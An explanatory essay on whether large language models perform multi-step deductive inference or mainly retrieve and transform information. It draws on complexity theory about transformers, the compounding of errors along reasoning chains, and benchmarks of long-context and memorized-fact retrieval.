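# Can language models reason step by step, or do they mainly find and translate information?

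## The question and the three abilities it compares

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these programs on a large share of what people have written, and the programs now answer questions, write software and work on mathematics. They are often said to be very good at finding relevant facts and converting text from one form into another, but much worse at drawing conclusions that take many dependent steps. Researchers disagree about whether this is true, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because "reasoning" can mean several things. *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, counts deduction, induction, abduction (inferring the likeliest explanation for an observation), analogy and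 common sense as reasoning. The claim at issue is about deduction, which means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the starting statements are, and then reasoning further from that conclusion.

### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. In this computation, called a forward pass, the model turns the text into numbers and passes them once through a fixed stack of layers. The software around the model then picks one of the possible tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word answer takes several hundred forward passes.

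A language model uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one, which limits what it can work out in a single pass. Writing intermediate text before the answer, called a chain of thought, helps because each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so later steps can use earlier results. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google Research showed that models did much better on arithmetic word problems when a worked example in the prompt led them to write a chain of thought. Others soon found that the words "Let's think step by step" had a similar effect.

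Reasoning models do this without prompting. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models first guessed answers directly, then wrote steps when a prompt told them to, and finally, as reasoning models, learned by trial and error to write useful steps. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) describes this training, which is called reinforcement learning. It starts with an ordinary language model and a set of questions whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each question, each consisting of a chain of thought and a marked final answer. The program checks the final answers, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model's layers to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. The cycle then repeats.

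The reward in that procedure usually depends only on the final answer, so a chain with a false step in the middle and a correct answer at the end gets the same reward as a sound one. The procedure can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, because if every attempt at a question fails, there is nothing to reward. It changes the model's probabilities but not its architecture, so a reasoning model is still a language model.

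### One question, three abilities

Suppose an employee asks a model whether Priya, a colleague, must renew her background check every year. The prompt includes the company's two-hundred-page handbook and, typed out above it, two rules and a fact:

- If someone is a project auditor, that person may use the archive room.
- If someone has a security clearance, that person must renew a background check every year.
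- Priya is a project auditor.

Nothing so far connects the archive room to the clearance, but a sentence on page 140 of the handbook does: "Only staff with a security clearance may use the archive room." Finding that sentence is retrieval, which means finding a stored or given fact that meets a need. Here the fact is in the text given to the model, but a fact can also come from the model's training, as it does when someone asks for the capital of Peru.

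The sentence must be rewritten to match the others before it can be used. It becomes "If someone may use the archive room, that person has a security clearance", or in the notation of first-order logic, ∀x (Archive(x) → Clearance(x)). This is an example of transformation, which means rewriting given content in another form while keeping its meaning. Translating a text into French and turning a table into a paragraph are also transformations. Transformation into a formal language, such as first-order logic or Lean (a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check), is called formalization.

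The remaining ability is inference, which means deriving a statement that is not among the premises, using rules that hold whatever the statements are about. Priya is an auditor, so she may use the archive room. That means she has a clearance, and so she must renew the check every year. This conclusion about Priya does not appear in any text. Each step depends on the one before it, so the proof depth is three. Proof depth is the number of dependent inference steps on the longest path from premises to conclusion.

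A mistake in any of the abilities can make the answer wrong. For example, the word "only" leads many people to read the handbook sentence as "If someone has a clearance, that person may use the archive room". This reverses the conditional, and nothing about Priya's background check follows from the reversed version. A model that made this mistake and then reasoned perfectly would reply that the rules do not settle the matter. The mistake would be in transformation, though it would look like a failure of inference. One can avoid this confusion by having the model do only the formalization and leaving the rest to a solver, a conventional program that decides whether a formal statement follows from others.

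The opposite confusion, mistaking retrieval for reasoning, is more troublesome. Background checks, clearances and yearly renewals appear together in many company documents, and a model could answer "yes" from that association without taking any of the three steps. The central complaint of *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) is that a correct final answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The paper distinguishes memorization, which reproduces a known string of text almost exactly, from comprehension, a learned association that survives rewording, and from reasoning. One of its examples of comprehension is a test question about where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. The link between the words is enough to find the answer, "populated areas". Roughly speaking, memorization and comprehension both fall under retrieval as defined above, and the paper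 has no separate category for transformation.

They add that training further complicates this, because the same question can test different abilities depending on how many similar problems the model has seen. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may solve the next by repeating a familiar procedure.

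### Is inference just another rewriting?

The line between transformation and inference is easy to attack, because inference can be described as rewriting text. Each step about Priya uses modus ponens, the rule that from "P" and "if P then Q" one may conclude "Q". Applying the rule amounts to matching one sentence against the words between "if" and "then" and copying out whatever comes after. A proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules, works on symbols in just this way, and nobody denies that what it accepts are proofs. Definitions in the field also support this view. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes formal reasoning as explicit, rule-based manipulation of symbols, and *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning in language models as "structured transformations" of given information. So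 anyone who grants that models are excellent at transformation may seem to have granted that they can infer.

They have granted less than that. An inference rule must carry truth from premises to conclusion whatever the content. If "zorb" replaces "project auditor" and "may plim" replaces "may use the archive room", the conclusion still follows. A system that gets the auditor right and the zorb wrong does not have the rule, only something that resembles it when the content is familiar. A content effect is a change in logical accuracy caused by what the statements are about, when their logical form stays the same. The same requirement applies to computer programs. Program semantics are the exact rules for what each construct of a programming language does when it runs, and they apply whatever the program is for. Execution prediction tests a model's grasp of these rules by asking it what a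 program will output, without running it.

A good translation also preserves truth for any content, so that property alone does not distinguish inference from translation. The archive rule is still the archive rule when translated into French, then German, then logic, but applying modus ponens three times produces a new statement about Priya, which can serve as a premise for a fourth step. Modus ponens stays valid however long the chain is, so a system that really has the rule, and has enough room to write, should manage thirty steps just as it manages three.

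A single step can still count as either translation or inference. For example, "If someone has no clearance, that person may not use the archive room" means the same as the rewritten handbook rule. A translator might produce it as a paraphrase, while a logician would call it contraposition, which is an inference. This ambiguity doesn't seem important here, because the claim about language models concerns long chains, and thirty dependent steps are clearly more than a paraphrase.

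Nwadike and colleagues require more than composition. They define reasoning as a search through a sequence of states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, where x is the problem and each f is a step. The choice of the next step depends on the state just reached, and the process stops at the first state s_k that satisfies a test H(x, s_k) = 1, meaning that the goal has been reached. It counts as a search because neither the steps nor their number is fixed beforehand. A model given only the three rules about Priya has hardly anything to search for. Given all the rules in the handbook, most of them irrelevant, it has to find out which one applies next and recognize when it has finished. This is a sensible description of hard problems but a rather strict definition of reasoning, since someone who follows a proof along a path laid out in advance is surely inferring too.

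Whether an inference is correct also depends on the standard used. Standard logics of obligation allow the step from "Priya must renew the check" to "Priya must renew the check or burn it", which hardly anyone would accept in conversation. This is known as Ross's paradox. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on patterns of this sort. Where formal validity and everyday acceptability coincide, reasoning models did well, and so did ordinary models that wrote out their steps. Where the two differ, the reasoning models' agreement with everyday judgement dropped substantially, often below that of ordinary models built from the same base. A model that accepts the sentence about burning is correct by the formal definition of inference but mistaken by an everyday one, so a score on a "reasoning" test means little unless one knows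 which definition the test's designers used.

### Sometimes, on average, reliably

Even with the terms defined, the claim "language models can infer" can mean three things, and people on opposite sides of the argument often mean different ones.

The claim that language models can reason may mean that they sometimes infer correctly. One clear case is enough to establish this, however often models fail elsewhere. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Its training data could not have contained the solution, because nobody had found it before. Occasional correct inference is very useful where a proof checker or some other test can reject the bad attempts.

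Saying that a model can reason may mean that it infers correctly on average. A benchmark score measures this, but the score depends on the mix of questions. A model that scores 90% on a test where most proofs are two steps deep may still fail on proofs that are ten steps deep.

Or it may mean reliability, which is being right in practically every case, whatever the wording and the number of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it gets a chain of k steps right with probability pᵏ. At 99% per step, it gets ten steps right about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37%. To get a hundred steps right 99% of the time, it would need 99.99% accuracy on each. Real chains differ somewhat, because a model that rereads its work may catch an error, while one misread premise can ruin every later step. Still, a model can do well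 on short problems and fail on most long ones even if its accuracy at each step stays the same.

Much of the last two years' evidence looks less confusing in this light. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, reviews it. Apple researchers reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed completely on larger puzzles. Then reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A Santa Fe Institute study found models using surface shortcuts to pass carefully designed visual puzzles, and soon afterwards Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems. These results don't contradict each other. The models sometimes solve very hard problems, but their success on small puzzles did not carry over to larger ones. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University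 and Google, told the magazine that the goal is a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

The essay explicitly leaves open how chains of thought improve results. Mitchell writes that they do, that their text does not necessarily reflect what goes on inside the model, and that much of the text can be removed without making the results worse. It is not obvious what sort of process would have all those properties.

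### The positions

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who specialises in automated planning, gives the best-known sceptical answer. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he called what models do "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored items exactly, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, recombining material as it goes, so it can produce new text but cannot be trusted to reproduce old text. His main evidence was a test on Blocks World, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems. When his group disguised the names of the objects and actions without changing the logic, the model's accuracy fell sharply. The disguise did not affect conventional planning programs.

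Kambhampati has since extended the account to GPT-4's successors. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the training of reasoning models as compiling reasoning into retrieval. In their account, an external checker identifies the right answers, and repeated training builds its verdicts into the model's guesses, for longer and longer problems. In support, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam et al., 2026), a study from the same group, found that reinforcement learning made solutions more accurate without making the written steps any more valid. In July 2026, Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the models' method lies "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching, and that each model has an "inference horizon", a limit on how far its training enables it to follow steps.

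The weak point of this position is how broadly it uses the word "retrieval". If a process can take premises it has never seen and derive a correct conclusion that nobody has written, for any content and at any length, then it is inference, however the model learned it. The position is therefore distinctive only if models can't do this. To Kambhampati's credit, it predicts that performance should drop when familiar words are removed and that models should fail beyond some length. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) examines the question more directly, treating written steps and stored memory as competing influences on the same answer. Its experiments planted misleading cues in a model's chain of thought, altered the model's memory through further training, and tracked how the final answer changed.

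Others hold that models do infer, but with noise and to a limited depth. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) argues for this using a deliberately simple task, decoding words in which every letter has been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A system that applied the rule exactly would score 100% at every shift. One that had only memorized would do well only on shifts common on the internet, above all 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers. One that had a small chance of error at each step would do worse on larger shifts, which take more steps.

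GPT-4 applied the rule imperfectly, with signs of both memorization and occasional slips. It scored zero at most shifts when it answered directly, and averaged 32% when it worked letter by letter. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, then recovered between 20 and 25, apparently because the model could go forward instead (a shift of 25 back is one step forward). It also spiked at 13. Accuracy was 70% when the decoded word was common, but 26% when it was an improbable string of letters. The model was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could follow the rule but applied it inconsistently to letters. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the models combine memorization with a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning. Decoding is strictly a transformation, and the percentages come from models of 2023 and 2024, but the argument depends on the pattern of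 errors rather than the percentages. Recalling stored answers would not become gradually less accurate as the number of operations increased.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, provides the evidence on depth. As its puzzles grew more complex, reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of reasoning while their accuracy slipped. Beyond a threshold that differed between models, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that threshold, the models also began to write less, although they had plenty of room to write more. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results were wrong, the product of a training quirk in models now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He may well be right about these particular puzzles, but that would show only that newer models reach their threshold at greater complexity, not that they have none.

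Bubeck believes that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes a related position in its title but concedes that such models do not understand or know anything in the philosophically demanding sense that involves mental states. The concession matters little here, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on the mental states of whatever derived it.

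Mitchell doubts that anyone can answer the question yet. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she recalls Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed whenever it could not see the questioner or the questioner did not know the answer, because it was reading the questioner's face. Mitchell describes an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams and could still do the task when the experimenters left the diagrams out. She says computer scientists seldom learn experimental method or repeat each other's studies. She also borrows psychology's distinction between competence and performance. A student may know how to solve a problem but freeze in the exam, or may have memorized the solution and be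 lost when the problem changes slightly, so neither failure nor success is enough to establish what the student can do.

Her complaint is strongest against broad terms like "understanding", and she mentions that one philosopher has counted 25 kinds of it. It is weaker against the narrower question about inference, because an experimenter can invent the rules and the words in them, fix the proof depth in advance and check the answers with a solver. Controls are still needed, but they are not hard to devise. In Priya's case, an experimenter could remove the archive sentence from the handbook and ask again. The premises would no longer settle the matter, so a model that still answered "yes" would probably have been guessing the first time.

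## What theory says about inference in transformers

Some limits on inference follow from how language models are built, so mathematicians can prove them without testing any model. Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token in the text. Each layer changes all the vectors at once, in two stages. The first stage, attention, compares a token's vector with those of earlier tokens and mixes in information from the ones that match best, which makes it a kind of retrieval. The second stage applies a small fixed computation to each vector separately.

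A layer handles every token at the same time, so it can make thousands of lookups, but a lookup that depends on another's result has to happen in a later layer. A model with 32 layers can therefore do at most 32 rounds of dependent lookups in one forward pass, however wide its layers are.

Handling all the tokens at once also makes it practical to train transformers on so much text. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill of New York University and Ashish Sabharwal of the Allen Institute for AI prove what the limit is for transformers, and they suspect that any architecture with this training advantage will have similar limits.

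### The class TC⁰

The theorem compares transformers with circuits. A circuit here is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate computes a simple yes-or-no function of its inputs. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same for every input length n and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with n (like n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ). These circuits may use only AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

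Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC⁰ contains every problem a transformer can solve in a single pass. The basic idea is to replace each part of a layer with a small circuit, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Attention averages many numbers, which requires majority gates. Because the number of layers is fixed, joining these circuits gives a circuit of fixed depth. The proof assumes that the model stores each number with about log n bits, enough to record a position in the text. Chiang (2024) showed in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* that the limit still holds at precision far beyond what is practical.

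Deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and Horn clauses is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. A Horn clause is, roughly, a rule of the form "if A and B, then C", like the rules about Priya's background check. This problem is as hard as any in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. So if TC⁰ is smaller than P, no transformer can make such deductions correctly in one pass for inputs of every length.

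Complexity theorists generally believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, but Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026. Limits that don't depend on this assumption are rarer. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) credits Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu with the first ones for GPT-style transformers. The TC⁰ theorem also applies to perfect solutions on inputs of unbounded length, so it does not rule out a transformer that solves every case up to some size.

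### Following a chain, with and without written steps

That size can be larger than expected. Suppose a company lists its staff from the top down, one line each ("Ben's manager is Ana", "Cleo's manager is Ben" and so on), and someone asks who is eight levels above Zoe. The obvious method is to find Zoe's manager, then that person's manager, and so on, which takes eight lookups, each depending on the one before.

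A transformer can do it in fewer rounds, because it can work on every line of the list at once. In the first round, it finds each manager's own line and copies the name from it, so every line now records the person two levels up. In the second round, it looks up that person's line, which records someone two levels further up, so every line now records the person four levels up. The third round reaches eight levels. The distance doubles each round, so a chain of n links takes about log₂ n rounds, which is seven for a hundred links and ten for a thousand.

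Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used this doubling to build a transformer that decides whether a path connects two points in a network. For n points it needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A model that can repeat some of its layers more often for longer inputs can therefore handle networks of any size. A model with 32 layers can handle 128 points, and one with 80 layers about 2.1 billion. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million for 128 points and 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. It also uses some attention to later tokens, which ordinary language models lack.

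Training can apparently produce solutions of this kind. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers to track five objects through a long series of shuffles, where each new arrangement depends on the one before. They measured how many shuffles the best model of each depth could follow with at least 95% accuracy. That number doubled with about every 4.8 extra layers, close to the four layers per doubling in one of their theoretical constructions. Doubling the width of the layers added only about seven shuffles.

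The staff question is much simpler if the model writes out its steps. It writes "Zoe's manager is Yusuf", looks up Yusuf's line, writes "Yusuf's manager is Xenia", and continues. Each sentence covers one link and needs only one lookup, so a few layers are enough for a chain of any length, as long as the text fits in the model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can take in).

### What written steps add

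Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes. For an input of length n, a number of steps proportional to log n adds at most slightly to that power. With a number proportional to n, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. With about n² steps, it can decide whether a directed path connects two points. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which include deduction from Horn clauses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit of T gates can, even at fixed precision.

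Transformers can solve more problems as their chains of thought get longer. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that chains of r(n)¹⁺ᵋ steps can solve problems that chains of r(n) steps can't, for any positive ε, however small. The argument builds on the time hierarchy theorem, a long-established proof that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

Many of these proofs have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape with a moving head. The transformer writes tokens that record each step of the machine. To find the symbol now under the head, it adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote at that step. Then it applies the machine's rule and writes the next step.

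In each step, the model retrieves something from its own text and applies a small fixed rule, and enough of these steps can carry out any computation. So language models may still be able to infer even if Kambhampati is right that they are essentially retrieval systems. However, the proofs require every retrieval to be exact, and he describes the models' retrieval as approximate.

### How errors compound

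A model completes a chain of n steps with probability pⁿ if it gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent and nothing corrects them. This probability falls to one half when pⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives n ln p = ln 0.5, so the chain length is n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Chance that one step is right | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
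|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

For small error rates, the half-way length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete chains ten times as long. Requiring success 99% of the time replaces ln 0.5 with ln 0.99, which divides the length by 69 whatever the error rate. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right has an even chance of completing 693 steps, but it is 99% reliable only up to about ten.

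If errors are not independent, a model can complete long chains more or less often than the formula predicts. The chance that a whole chain is right is still a product, but each factor is the chance that a step is right *given* that all the earlier ones were, and these factors can differ. Suppose that a model never errs on half of its problems and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It averages 99% per step, but it completes 100 steps about 57% of the time, compared with 37% if every step independently had a 99% chance of being right. Its success rate never falls below 50%, however long the chain. But if later steps are harder, perhaps because there is more text to search, success falls faster than the formula predicts. If the error rate rises steadily from near zero to 2% at step 100 and 4% at step 200, the model completes 100 steps about 36% of the time but 200 steps only about 2%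 of the time, compared with 13% at a constant error rate of 1%. Only measurements on long tasks can show which pattern real models follow.

Self-correction also affects the chance of success. If a model with a 1% error rate corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, the rate drops to 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But if it also changes 1% of its correct steps to wrong ones, the error rate rises to about 1.1% and success falls to 33%, which is worse than without checking. A proof checker avoids that problem because it never rejects a valid step. If the model makes ten independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, there is about a 99% chance that at least one is right, and the checker can identify it.

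### What a transformer can represent and what training finds

A proof that some transformer can carry out an algorithm does not mean that training will produce that transformer. Zhang, Li and colleagues demonstrated this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) with BERT, a small Google transformer that answers in a single pass. They tested it on artificial problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts ("Alice is happy"), some rules with one to three conditions, and a statement, and the model must say whether the statement follows. The adjectives are arbitrary, and no problem needs more than six dependent steps.

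The researchers first set BERT's parameters by hand. The first layer put the text into a convenient form, and each later layer applied every rule whose conditions already held. This version solved every problem up to ten steps deep.

Then they trained BERT in the ordinary way, on problems generated by two methods. In the first, a program chose facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. In the second, it decided which statements would be true and then chose facts and rules to fit. The correct way to reason is the same for both. At a depth of six, BERT trained on the first kind scored 95.5% on new problems of that kind but 57.3% on the second kind, not much better than guessing. Training on both kinds did not solve the problem. Accuracy at that depth was again above 95% on new problems from that mixture, but fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly altered the second method.

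BERT had learned statistical cues, including the number of rules. More rules allow more conclusions, so the answer is more often yes. In the first kind of data, the answer was yes for about 50% of the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. When the researchers rebalanced the training data to remove most of this cue, accuracy on depth-six problems of the second kind rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. They could not remove all the cues, because there are too many and they combine. BERT is far smaller than current models and could not write out its steps, so the result is weak evidence about what current models have learned. But it shows that a model that can represent the right algorithm can score almost perfectly on a test without having learned that algorithm.

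More recent work suggests that transformers have particular trouble learning unwritten chains. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers to follow links through strings of up to 256 letters. The models learned to follow one link at every length and two links only in strings of eight letters, but never learned to follow three. All these tasks are easy according to five of the study's six theories of what transformers can compute. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) says that the amount of data needed to learn an unwritten chain grows exponentially with the number of links, though starting with easier cases can reduce that amount considerably.

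Across all their tasks, Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. Even a correct prediction could be right for the wrong reason. According to some of the theories, for example, no transformer of the kind they describe can tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The trained models failed at this even on their training examples, which suggests that the obstacle was the training process.

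*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines which chains of thought a model can learn from short examples and then continue correctly on longer problems. It proves that, for an idealized learner with a fixed vocabulary, such chains solve only problems in TC⁰, so the extra power of writing out steps disappears. That power returns if the model has a supply of unique markers that grows with the problem, so that it can label each item and find it again, much as it can with the names in the staff list. With markers, small models trained on sequences of up to 30 shuffles could handle sequences about 1.7 times as long. Real models have fixed vocabularies, but their context windows are also limited, so a large enough fixed set of markers would be sufficient.

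This barrier may be less strict for real models. The proof relies on a version of C-RASP, a small programming language that moves information between positions in a text by counting. C-RASP is often a good guide to which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found that trained transformers could handle much longer inputs on simple pattern-recognition tasks that C-RASP can express, while their accuracy collapsed on tasks it can't. But C-RASP has no direct way to look something up by its content, and it wrongly classes the task of following a single link as hard. Altabaa and colleagues found that some transformers trained on strings of up to 32 letters could follow one link in strings of 256.

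### What theory cannot show about a particular model

A transformer that has learned a task up to some length cannot, in general, be trusted at every length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for transformers in general, there is no computable bound on how long the training examples must be to guarantee correct answers on all longer inputs. For transformers with fixed precision, a computable bound exists, but it is exponential.

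Theorems about the architecture also reveal little about what a large model has learned from its training text. Altabaa and colleagues tested five commercial and open language models with reasoning switched off. On long strings, all five failed to pick out the symbol in a given position, a task that the small transformers had learned. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every size tested. That fits the theory of written steps, but the theory could not have predicted which tasks GPT-5 would still get wrong.

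No theorem gives the value of p, the error rate per step. The same theorems apply to two models with the same architecture, but one may make ten times as many errors per step as the other and complete reasoning chains only a tenth as long.

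## Tests of finding facts in a text or in memory

The proofs about written steps assume that a model retrieves the right item every time. Retrieval tests measure how close real models come to that. Some tests hide a fact in a long text, like the sentence on page 140 of Priya's handbook. Others give the model only a question, so it has to recall the fact from its training.

### Facts hidden in a long text

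In 2023, Greg Kamradt popularized the needle-in-a-haystack test. He put a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park into a long collection of essays on other subjects, then asked models what to do in San Francisco. RULER, which Nvidia researchers released in 2024, made the test harder by adding decoys, several needles and chains of facts. A single needle is fairly easy to find, partly because, as *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out, it has nothing to do with the text around it. The question also usually repeats some of the needle's words.

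In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence that answers it. In one example, the hidden sentence says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model must know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on texts under 1,000 tokens but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, most of the other models scored less than half of what they had on short texts, although all of them were supposed to handle at least 128,000 tokens. The task was much easier at the same lengths when the question repeated the words of the hidden sentence.

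This is probably because attention works by matching, and a repeated word gives a strong match. Without a repeated word, the match depends on an association between the opera house and the city, and a longer text contains more tokens that match about as well by chance.

Small models show the difference clearly. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on NoLiMa and on a question-answering test from RULER:

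| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, question answering | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, question answering | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

The largest models now work with far longer texts. Their developers often report results on MRCR, a test built from a long conversation in which a user makes nearly the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about tapirs. The model must then reproduce one particular reply, for example the sixth poem. The survey *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) gives scores for the version with eight such requests. Near a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. The earlier GPT-5.2 had appeared nearly perfect, but it could take in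 only 256,000 tokens, so it could not be tested on longer texts.

Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on texts of 512,000 to a million, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. A million tokens is several long novels, so this is remarkable retrieval. But the final request in MRCR repeats the wording of the earlier ones, and the difficulty is in telling near-identical items apart. A high score does not show that a model would also connect the opera house with Dresden in a text of that length.

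### When the model has found everything

Language models can fail on a long text even when they can find the relevant information in it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du and colleagues (2025) gave five models problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, and lengthened the input with irrelevant material. Even when the models could still retrieve all the relevant information, their accuracy on the problems fell by 13.9% to 85%, at input lengths well within what they were supposed to handle.

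Distraction was not the whole cause either. Accuracy also fell when the researchers used blank space as the filler, when they put the evidence directly before the question, and even when they masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the relevant tokens. With the filler masked, its main remaining effect was to change the relevant tokens' positions, which models encode as part of the input. Models may use information less well at positions that were rare in training. The Qwen study offers some support for this, since adjusting the position encoding to suit the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%.

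Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the model write out the relevant passages first and then solve the problem from that copy, which turns a long task into a short one. On RULER, this raised GPT-4o's already high scores by up to four percentage points.

Tasks that require a model to combine what it finds are still hard for the newest models. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over long, fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate, 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra's is 41.7%. The test mixes finding, combining and professional judgement, so we can't tell from the scores which of the three causes the failures. The ProLong test partly avoids this problem because its answer depends on every fact in the text, so the model doesn't have to pick out the relevant ones.

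### Facts from training

Language models can recall well-known facts almost perfectly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the individual facts he wanted to combine, such as the atomic numbers of elements and the winners of Nobel Prizes, and it got 99.7% right. He had chosen facts that models were likely to know, leaving out the birthdays of Miss America winners, for example, because not all of those winners are famous enough for models to have memorized them.

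A model may also be able to retrieve a fact in only one direction. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" could not answer questions that started from B, a failure they called the reversal curse. A model trained on a sentence saying who composed an invented piece of music could describe the composer when given the name, but couldn't name the composer when given the piece. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The best-known example is Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

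The failure to name Cruise as Pfeiffer's son comes from how models store the fact, rather than from an inability to reverse it. When the prompt states that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother, models have no trouble inferring that he is her son. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but it does not make A more probable after B. A question about B then fails to bring up the fact, so the model has nothing to reverse.

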